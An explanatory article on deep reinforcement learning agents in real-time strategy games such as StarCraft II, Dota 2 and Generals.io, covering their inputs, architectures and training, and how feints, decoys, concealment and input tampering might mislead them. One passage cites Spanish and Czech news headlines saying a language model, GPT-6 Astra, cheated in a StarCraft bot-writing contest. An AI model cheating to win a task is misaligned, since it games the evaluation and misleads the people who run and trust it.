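# Deep reinforcement learning agents in real-time strategy games and their susceptibility to feints and deception

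## Real-time strategy games and the agents that learn to play them

Real-time strategy (RTS) games are war games in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time rather than in turns. Since 2019, programs called agents, trained by deep reinforcement learning (in which a neural network improves by trial and error), have played several of these games at or above the level of strong humans. Some agents have nevertheless sent armies to the wrong place or attacked targets whose defences they had misjudged. Human players deliberately provoke such errors with feints (shows of attack meant to draw the opponent's response to the wrong place) and decoys (things that look like a force but have little fighting value). Whether an agent falls for them depends on what the game hides, what the agent receives as input and how it was trained.

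### One decision in StarCraft

StarCraft, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998 and followed with StarCraft II in 2010, is the usual research example. Suppose two players are six minutes into a match of StarCraft II. Each started with one base and twelve workers, who gather minerals and gas. Players can spend this income on more workers and bases, which increase later income, or on soldiers they can use now. The first player has spent on growth and holds three bases: two close together, with most of the army between them, and a newer one near the edge of the map. The second player has more soldiers and needs to use them before the first player can turn the extra income into a larger army. The second player must decide which base to attack.

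That depends on things the second player cannot see. Under the fog of war, players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so almost everything on the far side is hidden. Suppose the second player's scout ran past the first player's newest base two minutes ago and found two gun towers and no soldiers. The screen still shows the base as the scout last saw it. There may be four towers by now, or the main army may have moved there, and the second player has to guess or spend resources on another scout. The first player also knows roughly what the scout saw and can use that to mislead the second player. A few soldiers left in plain view suggest a garrison. A small squad sent to the second player's base may make them call their attacking army home before they check how large the force behind it is.

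The size of the problem also makes these games difficult for a program. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible choices at each step at roughly 10²⁶. Feedback also comes late. The survey *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of deciding early which units to build and seeing the consequences only when the armies meet.

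Much of the other evidence on learned agents comes from Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) calls it a real-time strategy game, though most players would not, and for studying deception the label matters less than the rules. Dota 2 is a team battle game in which five players a side each control one hero, streams of weak computer-run soldiers march at the enemy base, and a team wins by destroying the main building there. It has the same fog of war. A team that sends four heroes to one side of the map leaves the other side thinly defended, and the opponents must work out from partial sightings where the four have gone. Dota 2 lacks the hidden economy, since nobody builds new bases or raises an army out of sight. Its evidence therefore bears more on where to attack and defend than on guessing what an enemy has produced.

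### Learning from wins and losses

In reinforcement learning, programmers define a reward, let the agent play, and adjust its network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it has observed. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every available action, and the program randomly selects an action according to those probabilities. Someone testing an agent can therefore see it respond differently to the same feint in the same position.

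Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play Generals.io, a browser game that shows the training procedure in its simplest form. Armies are numbers on a grid. When two armies fight, the larger one wins and is left with the difference between the two numbers. A player wins the game by capturing the enemy's "general". The agent receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other reward.

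A reward at the very end says little about which of several hundred moves deserved it. Agents therefore learn a second thing, the value function, which estimates future reward from a given situation. (Some agents learn a value for each action in a situation, called a Q-value.) Training then compares what happened after a move with what the value function had predicted. In its shortest form the comparison is

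δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimates before and after the move, and γ sets how much later reward counts. In Generals.io r is zero until the last move and the authors set γ to 1, so until then δ is simply the change in the agent's estimated prospects. Moves with a positive δ become more probable and moves with a negative one less so. Real systems blend this one-step figure with longer ones that wait for more of the game to unfold, but, as Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, points out, the result is only as good as the value estimate underneath. An agent whose value function overrates attacks on a certain kind of base will learn to make those attacks, at least until enough lost games correct the estimate.

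Fog of war makes that estimate much harder to learn. Vinyals and colleagues therefore gave the value function information from both players' sides of the game, but only during training. In a simplified test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without the opponent's information.

No such help is available during play, when the agent must act on partial observation. It sees little of the enemy at any moment, so a good policy must also depend on the history of the game. One way to supply that history is a network with memory. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent of Vinyals and colleagues, and OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent of Berner and colleagues, both contain a long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each moment to the next. Nobody specifies what those numbers should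 record. Whether the hidden state retains two gun towers, for example, may depend on how often remembering them helped to win games in training. Straka and colleagues instead chose by hand what their agent remembers. Their network receives extra map layers with facts about the past, such as where the enemy general was last seen, and a running record of the opponent's total army and land, which the game shows publicly, over the last 512 steps.

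These agents train mostly through self-play, in which an agent plays current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve at the same rate it does. Straka and colleagues used only the current copy. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest, while AlphaStar trained in a league, a population that includes agents trained only to find the others' weaknesses. None of the three played against humans during training, though AlphaStar began by imitating them.

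### What the agent receives

The agents in these matches almost never receive the screen image that human spectators see. AlphaStar receives an overview map and a list of the units it can currently observe, with their attributes. OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 numbers at every step, including the health and position of units. Berner and colleagues left out the screen image partly because drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times more computation. The Generals.io agent receives 38 map layers, each a grid of numbers.

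A cue about defensive strength is usually a few values. In AlphaStar's input, a gun tower is one entry in a list, with a unit type, owner, health and position. In Generals.io, a garrison is a single number on a cell. An agent that reads these values cannot mistake one image for another, as a hurried human might. It can still err when an entry is missing because the unit is in the fog, or when the entries are accurate but misleading, such as four real soldiers standing where an army usually stands. Some cues aren't tied to a location. For example, a player can use the public totals in Generals.io to work out the largest army the opponent could have gathered at home, even when none of it is visible.

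The formats also differ in how much information an agent has to seek out. OpenAI Five receives everything its team can see at once, whereas a human has to click around the map to find it. AlphaStar's final version works more like a human player. DeepMind (2019), which built it, announced that the agent now viewed the game through a camera, as a human does. The agent's list of units still includes all enemy units that its own units can see, but some attributes are missing for those outside the camera's frame, and moving the camera is an action that the policy has to choose. Vinyals and colleagues compared the two interfaces using agents trained only to imitate humans. The version with the camera beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent in 87% of games, compared with 96% for the version without it.

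### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

AlphaStar first learned by imitating anonymized human games, which alone put it above 84% of human players. It then spent 44 days in league training, during which the league grew to almost 900 distinct players. An early version lost an exhibition game to the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz in January 2019. Later that year, the final agents, one for each of StarCraft's three playable races, entered the public online ladder under anonymous accounts, with a cap of about 22 actions per five seconds. They reached Grandmaster, the top league, and finished above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these conditions did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play. Opponents on the ladder did not know they were playing AlphaStar and had little chance to find a trick that worked and use it again.

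After ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none on April 13, 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to find out whether creative or unfamiliar play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42 games to 29 teams. The wins include 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, but excluding those lowers the win rate only to about 99.0%. OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and hand-written rules choosing which items to buy. Its developers also removed four items that let a player control several units at once, to avoid the technical trouble of handling multiple units. Two of these items, the Illusion Rune and Manta Style, create false copies of a hero, so removing them also removed some of the game's decoys.

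### Agents in 2026

Training such agents no longer takes a large laboratory. Straka and colleagues trained theirs in seven days on four graphics processors. It led all ten weekly standings during a two-month run on the public Generals.io ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. By the time Straka wrote the walkthrough, it had slipped to second on the ladder as other people built on the released code. Generals.io is far smaller than StarCraft, but it is a good place to look for deception because Straka and colleagues list feints towards one flank among the things that make the game deep. Their experiments measure wins and losses, and none isolates how the agent responds to a feint. The win-loss record therefore cannot show how the best human it met won about a quarter of their games.

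A single hobbyist built a learned agent for Warcraft III, another Blizzard RTS game. Voss (2026) reports in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* that a Reddit user posting as ToraxXx presented the agent on October 18, 2026, after training it on one desktop computer with numerical inputs and no screen image. It wins nine games in ten against the game's "insane" computer opponent, which sees the whole map and collects double income. Voss describes the method as self-play, but also reports that the built-in opponent's income rose and fell during training to keep the agent's win rate near 50%, so at least part of the practice was against a scripted player. Beating that player is a real achievement, but it is little evidence of how the agent would cope with a human who bluffs.

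Pluto plays the older StarCraft: Brood War. According to its repository, *Pluto*, it is a single neural network, trained by self-play, that handles the whole game for all three races with no scripted play. In October 2026, Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra, de OpenAI, no pudo vencer a un bot humano* (2026) wrongly presented Pluto as a human's bot. They covered StarSkirmish, a contest that gives language models an hour to write a StarCraft bot in C++. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had beaten the other high-level bots in the contest, and only its match with Pluto was still unsettled.

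It is unclear how strong Pluto is. SMARTmania's *Umělé inteligenci není podvádění cizí, ve hře StarCraft chtěla vyhrát nekalým způsobem* (2026) reproduced a post by Kai McPheeters, who runs StarSkirmish, calling it the best StarCraft bot in the world. That is one organiser's opinion, and the repository gives no win rates. Nobody appears to have published an independent rating or an account of Pluto's weaknesses. Pluto counts its wins and losses against each opponent and uses the counts to choose its opening from a list of named builds. Apart from logs, it saves only these counts. If a rival keeps beating an opening with the same trick, Pluto can therefore drop that opening, but the network that plays the rest of the game does not change after training.

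## How a learned agent chooses where to attack

A learned agent's network turns its input into a score or a probability for each possible action, and the program picks an action from those numbers. Enemy defences influence the choice only by changing the numbers. A human player might first estimate how strong the defences are at each enemy base, but a learned agent usually has no separate step for this. The process is easiest to follow in a game with four possible targets.

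### A game with four targets

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a small game modelled on RTS games to study how well people understand a learned agent. The agent controls a tank at the centre of a map with four quadrants, which contain forts, towns, cities and other tanks, some hostile and some friendly. At each decision it must attack one quadrant. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies suffer damage. Forts and tanks can shoot. When the agent destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

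The network receives seven map layers, each a grid of 40 by 40 values. One layer gives the health of every object, and another marks each object as friend or enemy. The other five mark enemy tanks, small forts, big forts, towns and cities. No layer records how dangerous a target is. A strong enemy fort appears as a patch in the big-fort layer with a high value at the same place in the health layer, and the network has to learn what that combination leads to.

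What it learns is a Q-value for each quadrant: the points the agent can expect from attacking there, including the points from later decisions. The agent attacks the quadrant with the highest Q-value. Anderson and colleagues split this estimate into six, using a separate network for each type of reward: damage to enemy forts, destruction of enemy forts, the same two for friendly forts, and the same two for towns and cities. The agent adds them up:

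Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and c runs over the six types of reward. The split loses nothing, because the score is the sum of these six rewards. Unlike a single total, it lets a person see why the agent chose one target over another.

The table gives an invented example with two enemy forts. Three of the six estimates are zero throughout, so it leaves them out.

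| Expected points | Fort A | Fort B | Fort A, if the health layer shows it as weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemy forts | +45 | +40 | +45 |
| Destruction of enemy forts | +20 | +51 | +90 |
| Later damage to friendly forts | −50 | −30 | −50 |
| Total | 15 | 61 | 85 |

At first the agent attacks Fort B, which leads by 46 points. Then Fort A's health value drops, and the network raises its estimate for destroying it from 20 to 90. (A real network would probably adjust the other estimates too.) Fort A now leads by 24 points, so the agent attacks it instead. Changing one number in one layer redirects the attack, without the agent ever directly comparing the two forts' defences.

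Switching is sensible if the number is accurate, but it becomes risky when accurate numbers give a misleading picture. Nobody can tamper with the health layer in this game or falsify a tower's health in StarCraft, but a StarCraft player can decide which units are in view when the agent makes its choice.

### An error left over from training

The agent learned its estimates over 30,000 games with a method called SARSA, after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. After each move, training adjusts every component in this direction:

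Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is a prediction error like the δ of the value function, where r_c is the points of type c just received. The discount γ was 0.9, so points received one decision later counted 90% as much. The learning rate α, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 0.1. The symbol a′ is the action the agent actually took next. To explore, the agent acted at random on 90% of its moves at the start of training and on 10% by the end.

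This produced an error that Anderson and colleagues call "paranoia". The trained agent appeared never to attack an ally when it had any alternative, yet its estimates for harm to friendly forts were strongly negative for many attacks on enemies. This happened because some of the agent's random moves in training hit allies. SARSA learns the value of what the agent does in training, including accidents, so the harm from future accidents was counted in the estimates for harmless actions too. It remained in the estimates during play, even though the agent had stopped exploring and no longer had these accidents. A method that used the best available next action in place of a′ would have avoided this.

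*How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a later reanalysis, includes figures that show the size of the error. At the first decision in the study, the agent's best option had a Q-value of 31. That attack immediately earned 121 points, 21 for damage and 100 for destruction. If the agent's networks had predicted that gain correctly, they must also have predicted a loss of about 90 points afterwards. No Q-value in the study's 14 decisions was higher than 53.

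Such an error need not change the target. If it takes the same amount off all four quadrants, their order stays the same. It matters when it weighs more on some quadrants than on others, and one participant in the study described a case. By the third decision, this person wrote, the agent assigned a positive value to its own destruction, because a dead agent could do no more harm to its allies. It therefore attacked the largest base with the most health. That is one observer's interpretation, though it received the highest mark of any answer. If it is right, a side effect of training made the agent prefer the hardest target on the map. (Researchers later looked for errors of this general kind in a two-lane game called Tug of War.)

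### Testing which cues change the estimate

The six estimates show what the agent expects from a target but not which parts of the input produced that expectation. To identify those parts, Anderson and colleagues used saliency maps, which are images showing which parts of the input most affect a network's output. They made the maps by perturbation, which means changing a small part of the input, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes.

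Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, had developed a version of this for agents that play from screen images. Their program blurs a small region of the current image and calculates

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) stands for the network's raw action scores on the original image and π(I′) for its scores when the image has a blur around the point (i, j). Repeating this across the image gives a map of what the choice of action depends on. The same calculation with the value function gives a map of what the agent's estimated prospects depend on.

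One result from Greydanus and colleagues shows the risk of reading tactics into an agent's moves. In the table-tennis game Pong, an agent appeared to feint, luring the computer opponent's paddle to the bottom of the screen and then hitting the ball past it at the top. The saliency maps showed that while the agent set up the shot, its output depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The opponent always moved in the same way, so the agent could win the point with a fixed series of moves. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to that one opponent.

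Blurring suits images better than map layers, where a blurred fort may correspond to nothing that can exist in the game. Anderson and colleagues instead changed one property of one object at a time. Their program removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, made a big object small, turned a city into a fort, or changed an object's health by 30%. After each change it recalculated the estimates, and the larger the difference, the brighter the object appeared on the map for that property. To make brightness comparable between maps, they divided each difference by the largest one found for that property and reward type in 16,855 episodes.

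The health map comes close to a direct test of whether a displayed sign of defensive strength affects the agent. A bright fort means that the estimate is sensitive to the fort's health, but the effect may be too small to change which target the agent chooses. Changing one property at a time can also miss cues that matter only in combination, such as a weak fort next to a strong tank. Critics have also questioned how much saliency maps explain in general.

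### Whether people can predict the next target

Anderson and colleagues then tested whether these displays help people. They recruited 124 students who were not computer science majors and had never taken an AI course. Of these, 97 had played RTS games for at least ten hours. One group saw only the game and the agent's moves. The other groups also saw saliency maps, bar charts of the six estimates for each quadrant, or both. For each of the same 14 decisions, participants predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, then saw its move and any explanation. At the end they described in writing how the agent made its decisions.

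People who had both bar charts and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had neither (p = 0.005). The bar charts seem to have contributed more, since participants who saw them, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). Only eight people noticed the exaggerated estimates of harm to allies, and all eight had seen the bar charts. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, often throwing itself into suicidal attacks. Fifteen people noticed this, and ten of them had seen the maps.

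Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the group with no explanations chose the right quadrant. On others, no group beat the 25% expected from random guessing. In two of the hard cases, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. In another, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, because it was low on health or threatened an ally, but the agent attacked a different enemy. Anyone trying to bait an agent has to predict what will attract it, and in this study people with experience of strategy games often could not.

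On three decisions, participants who saw both displays were the least accurate and those who saw neither were the most accurate. Participants who saw both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for all the others combined. The longer journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), reports that the combined display required disproportionate mental effort.

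Koujalgi and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was the marking. A prediction counted as right or wrong, so someone who named the agent's second choice did no better than someone who named its last. They proposed to measure how much worse the predicted action was in the agent's own estimation:

loss in value = V(action the agent chose) − V(action the person predicted)

At the first decision, the four quadrants had values of 31, −28, −284 and −313. A person who predicted the second-best quadrant would lose 59 points, and one who predicted the third-best would lose 315. A simpler measure counts how many places down the agent's ranking the predicted quadrant was. Neither measure showed a significant difference between the four groups in the 2019 data (p = 0.87 for value and 0.59 for rank). The case for these displays therefore rests on the descriptions people wrote, and there is no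 good evidence that the displays help people predict the next target.

A misleading cue would have had to shift these estimates by more than 59 points to move the attack to the second-best quadrant at that first decision, and by more than 300 to move it to either of the others. How easily a cue can redirect an agent therefore depends on how close the estimated values of its options already were, as well as on the cue.

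### Why AlphaStar works differently

AlphaStar has far too many options to score each one and take the highest. Even scoring only the type of action, without units or targets, has worked badly in StarCraft II. In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), which trained agents entirely from recordings of human games, Q-learning agents that did this won none of their games against the "very hard" built-in opponent. Several more cautious methods based on these scores, called Q-values, won 83–84%, about the same as an agent that only imitated the recordings.

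AlphaStar's network instead outputs probabilities. Its value function estimates the prospects of a whole situation, and Vinyals and colleagues used it only in training. During a match, AlphaStar therefore doesn't calculate how many points an attack on a particular base would earn, or how much it would improve the chance of winning. A match requires 55 million of the network's 139 million weights. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) includes a visualisation of an early version during a match. It shows some of the places the agent might click, along with a predicted outcome for the game but no separate prediction for each place.

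### Where defences enter AlphaStar's input

Most information about defences arrives in the list of units and buildings, which has room for 512 entries. According to the input table that Vinyals and colleagues published, an entry can include a unit's type, health, shields and the time until its weapon can fire again. For an enemy outside the camera's frame, the agent receives only the owner, the position and a code that distinguishes, for example, a unit in view from a remembered building. To find out whether a group of off-camera enemies are workers or heavy soldiers, the agent has to move the camera or rely on what it saw earlier.

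When an enemy building goes out of sight in the fog of war, it stays on the agent's list as a snapshot of its last known state, but an enemy soldier disappears from the list. If AlphaStar scouts a base with two gun towers and ten soldiers and the scout then leaves, the list still contains the towers but not the soldiers, even if they have not moved. The input therefore omits the mobile defences, which are often most of the base's defence.

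Some units in StarCraft II can create hallucinations, which are harmless illusory copies of units. The agent's input list of units has a field that marks hallucinations, but the interface withholds whatever a human player could not see. An enemy hallucination that would fool a human should therefore appear in the list unmarked, with a type, position and health like a real unit.

The second part of the input is a map of 128 by 128 cells, with layers for terrain, visibility and the owner of whatever stands in each cell. Another layer shows where units are under attack, which is an obvious way for a diversion to influence the network. These alerts show that a base is under attack, but the network has to get the size of the attacking force from the unit list. The third part consists of single numbers, such as the agent's own resources, the game time and any enemy upgrades that a human player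 would know about.

### From the input to a target

Different parts of the network process the unit list, the map and the single numbers. A transformer, the type of network also used in language models, processes the list. It describes each unit with a vector, which is a row of numbers, and takes all the other units into account when calculating it. The vector for an enemy base can therefore reflect the towers next to it. Nobody programmed a rule for adding up the towers, so if the network represents "well defended" at all, it learned to do so because that helped it imitate humans or win.

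The network then copies the unit vectors onto the map through "scatter connections". *TStarBot-X* (2020), an open reimplementation of AlphaStar, describes how each vector goes into the map cell where its unit stands, while cells without units receive zeros. The map-processing part can then relate the units to the terrain, such as a ramp that an attacking army would have to climb.

AlphaStar's memory is an LSTM. According to *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019), which summarises the details DeepMind released, the network condenses the units, the map and the numbers into one vector each, joins the three, and feeds them into the LSTM with the hidden state from the previous step. If the ten scouted soldiers still influence AlphaStar after they have left the list, they do so mainly through this hidden state.

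The network then builds the action in stages. It chooses a type of action, such as moving or attacking, then how long to wait before looking again, whether to queue the order, which units should carry it out, and finally the target. Each choice becomes an input to the next. Leaving out the waiting and queueing, the probability of a particular attack is

P(attack, units, target) = P(attack) × P(units | attack) × P(target | attack, units)

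AlphaStar chooses to attack before its network works out probabilities for the targets. Those probabilities always add up to 100%, however bad all the targets are. A general reason to stay at home, such as strong defences everywhere, therefore has to lower the probability of attacking before AlphaStar makes that choice. AlphaStar can still call the army back later, but it decides in advance when it will next observe the game. The wait averages about 370 milliseconds and can last several seconds.

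The target takes one of two forms: a unit or a point on the map. For a unit, the network compares a "query" vector, which reflects the hidden state and the choices made so far, with a "key" vector for each unit on the list. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) describes the same mechanism for picking the agent's own units and for picking a target. Multiplying query and key gives each candidate a score, and the scores become probabilities:

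p_i = exp(score_i / T) / Σ_j exp(score_j / T)

The temperature, T, controls how strongly the program favours the highest score. Yekun gives it as 0.8 for target units. Suppose only two enemy buildings are possible targets, with hypothetical scores of 2.0 and 1.2. The program would pick the first 73% of the time and the second 27%. If the agent then sees a new tower beside the first building and that building's score falls to 1.2, the chances become 50% each. A cue that would have changed the agent's choice in the four-quadrant game may only change the probabilities here.

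If the target is a point, the network works from the map. It starts with a coarse grid of 16 by 16 cells, enlarges it step by step to 256 by 256, and gives every point a score. The temperature here is 0.3, which favours the best point much more strongly, so the same gap of 0.8 between two scores now means odds of about 14 to 1. A player can order an army to walk to a point and fight whatever it meets. The agent can choose a specific enemy unit only within the camera's view, but it can send soldiers to a point outside it, so the interface lets it attack a base without looking at it first.

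Vinyals and colleagues measured how much these components contribute by adding them one after another to an agent that only imitated humans. Its win rate against the built-in "elite" opponent rose from 7% to 36% with the pointer network that selects units, to 71% with the transformer, and to 87% with scatter connections. The agent's strength depends on relating units to each other and to the map. They did not run an equivalent of the health test in the four-quadrant game, which would mean altering one tower and watching the target probabilities.

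Later agents have kept much of this design. *TStarBot-X* also uses a pointer network to choose a target unit. To select the agent's own units, its developers first tried a separate yes-or-no decision for each one, but this often left out a few units that should have joined the action. *TacticCraft* (2025) describes DI-Star, another agent on the AlphaStar pattern, as reading unit type, health and shields through a transformer and passing the result to an LSTM. OpenAI Five also selects its target unit by comparing keys, according to a network diagram from OpenAI (2018). Its developers separately studied what the agent's hidden state predicts about coming attacks.

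### How training shapes the choice of target

Agents differ in how much their choice of target reflects what wins and how much it reflects human habit. The agents of Mathieu and colleagues are an extreme case, because even the versions that learned from reward used it to adjust only the type of action and the waiting time. They still chose units and targets by imitating human players from roughly the top fifth of the online ladder. Such an agent may have learned when attacking tends to win, but it attacks where those humans would have attacked. These agents still won about 90% of games against an earlier AlphaStar version that only imitated humans, though they were far weaker than the final AlphaStar.

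These agents also show that an agent may need little memory against a weak opponent. Mathieu and colleagues found that imitation agents with an LSTM won 70% of games against the built-in "very hard" opponent, while agents with no memory won 84%. A transformer-based memory reached 89%, but only with twice as much training. The team therefore used agents without memory in their main experiments. Once enemy soldiers return to the fog, they no longer influence where such an agent attacks. The built-in opponent evidently did not exploit this often enough to matter, but a human who deliberately hides an army might.

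Reward also shaped the full AlphaStar's choice of targets. Vinyals and colleagues added a method called UPGO, which stops later mistakes from counting against an earlier good decision. A well-aimed attack can earn credit even if the agent wastes the advantage. In a simplified test, UPGO raised the win rate from 73% to 82%. Training also penalized AlphaStar throughout for departing from human play, so its choice of targets probably still partly reflects the players it first imitated.

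The agent is not trained separately to judge defences. If an attack fails because an army was hidden in the fog, training makes the whole order less likely, and the network has to learn over many games which part of the situation signalled the danger. The value function had information about both sides during training, so it could lower its estimate as soon as the attackers set off. The policy had no information about the hidden army. It could learn from the visible signs only how often similar-looking bases had turned out to be defended, and that frequency depended on the opponents it met in training.

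## What a feint is and when being fooled is a mistake

Broadly, a feint is any show of attack or strength meant to draw a response to the wrong place, but soldiers define it more narrowly. *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a US Army field manual, reserves the word for an offensive action that makes contact with the enemy to mislead them about where or when the main attack will come. It calls the same kind of action without contact a demonstration. *Military Deception* (2012), a manual for all the US armed services, gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War. Nearly 17,000 Marines waited aboard ships after rehearsing landings in plain view, and the threat of an invasion from the sea tied down at least seven Iraqi divisions while the real offensive came by land. In StarCraft, the difference between a feint and a demonstration is whether the squad at the edge of the base opens fire.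 An agent may move its army in either case, so the broader definition is more useful here.

*Military Deception* also requires a deception to produce an action or a failure to act, not merely a false belief. Its planners ask what the target will see, think and do. Researchers can record a game-playing agent's input and actions exactly, but what it "thinks" is much harder to establish. A feint against an agent therefore works if it changes what the agent does in a way that helps the opponent.

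### Feints and related tricks

| Term | How it misleads | StarCraft example |
|---|---|---|
| Feint | A show of attack or strength draws a response to the wrong place | A squad approaches the north base, then withdraws as the main army attacks the south |
| Diversion | A real but small attack draws away a larger force | Eight soldiers shoot workers until the enemy army comes home |
| Decoy | Something with little fighting value looks like a force or a defence | Hallucinated soldiers stand at an empty base |
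| Bluff | A player acts as if a force were stronger or weaker than it is | Four soldiers hold a ramp as if an army stood behind them |
| Concealment | A player keeps a real force out of sight | The army waits in the fog beside a base that looks empty |
| Input tampering | Someone alters the data on its way to the agent | A program changes a gun tower's health from 400 to 40 |
| Misleading reward | The training score favours the wrong behaviour, with no deceiver involved | An agent trained on points for destroyed buildings demolishes minor bases while losing the match |

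These terms overlap because some describe a purpose and others a method. For example, a player who marches hallucinated soldiers towards the north base is using decoys to make a feint. A bluff misrepresents what a force is, while a feint misrepresents where the attack will come.

*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) separates "mimetic" deception, which creates false beliefs, from "cryptic" deception, which hides the truth. In the input of an agent like AlphaStar, a decoy adds an entry to the list of units, while concealment keeps one off it. Tampering falsifies an entry when nothing in the game has changed. A hallucination is still a decoy, even though its entry is misleading, because the game's own rules produce it and a human opponent would see the same thing. (Attacks on an agent's inputs are a separate field of research.)

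### A raid that does real damage

Suppose eight soldiers slip into an enemy base and kill ten workers. The enemy's army of forty, on its way to attack, turns back to deal with them. *Feint Behaviors and Strategies* (Liu and Peng, 2024) would not count this raid as a feint, because it describes a feint as gaining nothing itself and only preparing the action that follows. The Department of the Army would call the raid a diversion, a term its manual uses for any attack, alarm or feint that draws forces away from the main operation. The raid could also be a feint if its purpose was to mislead the enemy about the main attack.

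One way to tell whether the raid was a feint is to ask whether it would have been worth making if the army had kept going. If ten workers were worth more than the soldiers lost, the raid was worthwhile on its own and the army's return was an extra benefit. If they were worth less, the plan depended on the enemy's response, and the raid was mainly a feint.

For the defending agent, the label matters less than the size of its response. It would lose more workers if it ignored the raid. If twelve soldiers could have dealt with the raiders, sending forty instead of a sensible twelve looks like an error. But if the agent could see only the first eight raiders, and in most games an army follows close behind, bringing everyone home might have been the best decision.

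### A formal model of feints

At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Liu and Peng presented what they described as the first comprehensive formalization of feints in multi-player games. They define a feint as a sequence of actions that deceives opponents and soon leads to highly rewarded actions. Their main example is boxing. In a punch, the arm goes out, the fist lands and the arm comes back. The return is roughly the outward movement in reverse, so a program can build a feint from pieces of a real punch. It can cut the outward movement short and play it backwards, do something similar with the return movement, or find two moments when the body is in nearly the same position and skip everything between them. The resulting movement might deceive an opponent because it starts like an attack, but it never lands.

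Each feint comes with a real attack. The program chooses the attack first and then searches backwards for a feint that ends in a position from which the attack can start. Timing decides whether the pair works:

t(opponent's guard ends) < t(real blow lands) < t(opponent's next blow lands)

A feint can fail because it is too short, so the opponent is still guarding when the real blow arrives, or because it is too long, so the opponent hits first. Timing matters similarly in an army's feint, where the main attack has to arrive after the defenders have left and before they can return.

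To train a player to feint, Liu and Peng give it a second policy network with its own reward. Points scored by the follow-up blow count for much more than points scored during the feint. The formula combines this short-term reward with a longer-term one, at initial weights of 0.67 and 0.33. Another term rewards feints that lead to situations and actions the players would not otherwise reach. Before using a feint, the program simulates both the feint with its follow-up attack and ordinary play of the same length. It uses the feint only if the feint and attack together score better.

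They tested this in a simulated boxing game with 22 types of move, once with two players and once with two teams of three, and ran both versions with four standard learning algorithms. Without feints, the players mostly ended up with similar rewards. When one player could feint, it finished clearly ahead of its opponents under all four algorithms, and in the six-player game it also finished ahead of its own teammates. Feinting generally added less than 5% to the computing time.

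The size of the advantage is uncertain because Liu and Peng show it only as curves, without exact rewards or error bars. Its cause is also unclear. Only the feinting player could simulate two plans and choose the better one, so some of the gain may have come from planning ahead rather than from deception. A control player that could simulate plans in the same way but not feint would have helped separate the two effects.

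The paper also tests feinting in a six-player game based on AlphaStar and built from 888 existing policies. Agents that could feint had an exploitability (how much a best-responding opponent could gain against them) of about 0.049, compared with 0.097 for the others. This 1.98-fold improvement is the paper's headline figure. But Liu and Peng calculated exploitability with their own reward formula, not from wins and losses in StarCraft, and they do not describe what an army's feint looked like. The test does not show whether AlphaStar would be fooled by a feint.

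Their model of how to build a feint covers the movements of a body, and its main test is a fight between players who can see each other. It has no fog of war, no travel across a map and no army to divide between bases. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) comes closer to an army's feint, although it analyses a mathematical game rather than a trained StarCraft agent. An attacker moves through a network of places towards one of two goals, and only the attacker knows which goal is real. After each move, the defender sees where the attacker went and assigns some defences to one goal. The attacker wants to arrive at the real goal when it has as few defences as possible. Heading towards the false goal may draw defences there, but a detour also gives the defender more turns to add them.

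### Bluffing in Stratego

The clearest examples of bluffing by a learned agent come from Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces and cannot see the ranks of the opponent's. When two pieces meet, the players reveal both ranks and remove the weaker piece. The exception is the Spy, a very weak piece that captures the strongest piece, the 10, if it attacks first. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, an agent trained entirely through self-play. It won 42 of 50 ranked online matches against strong human players.

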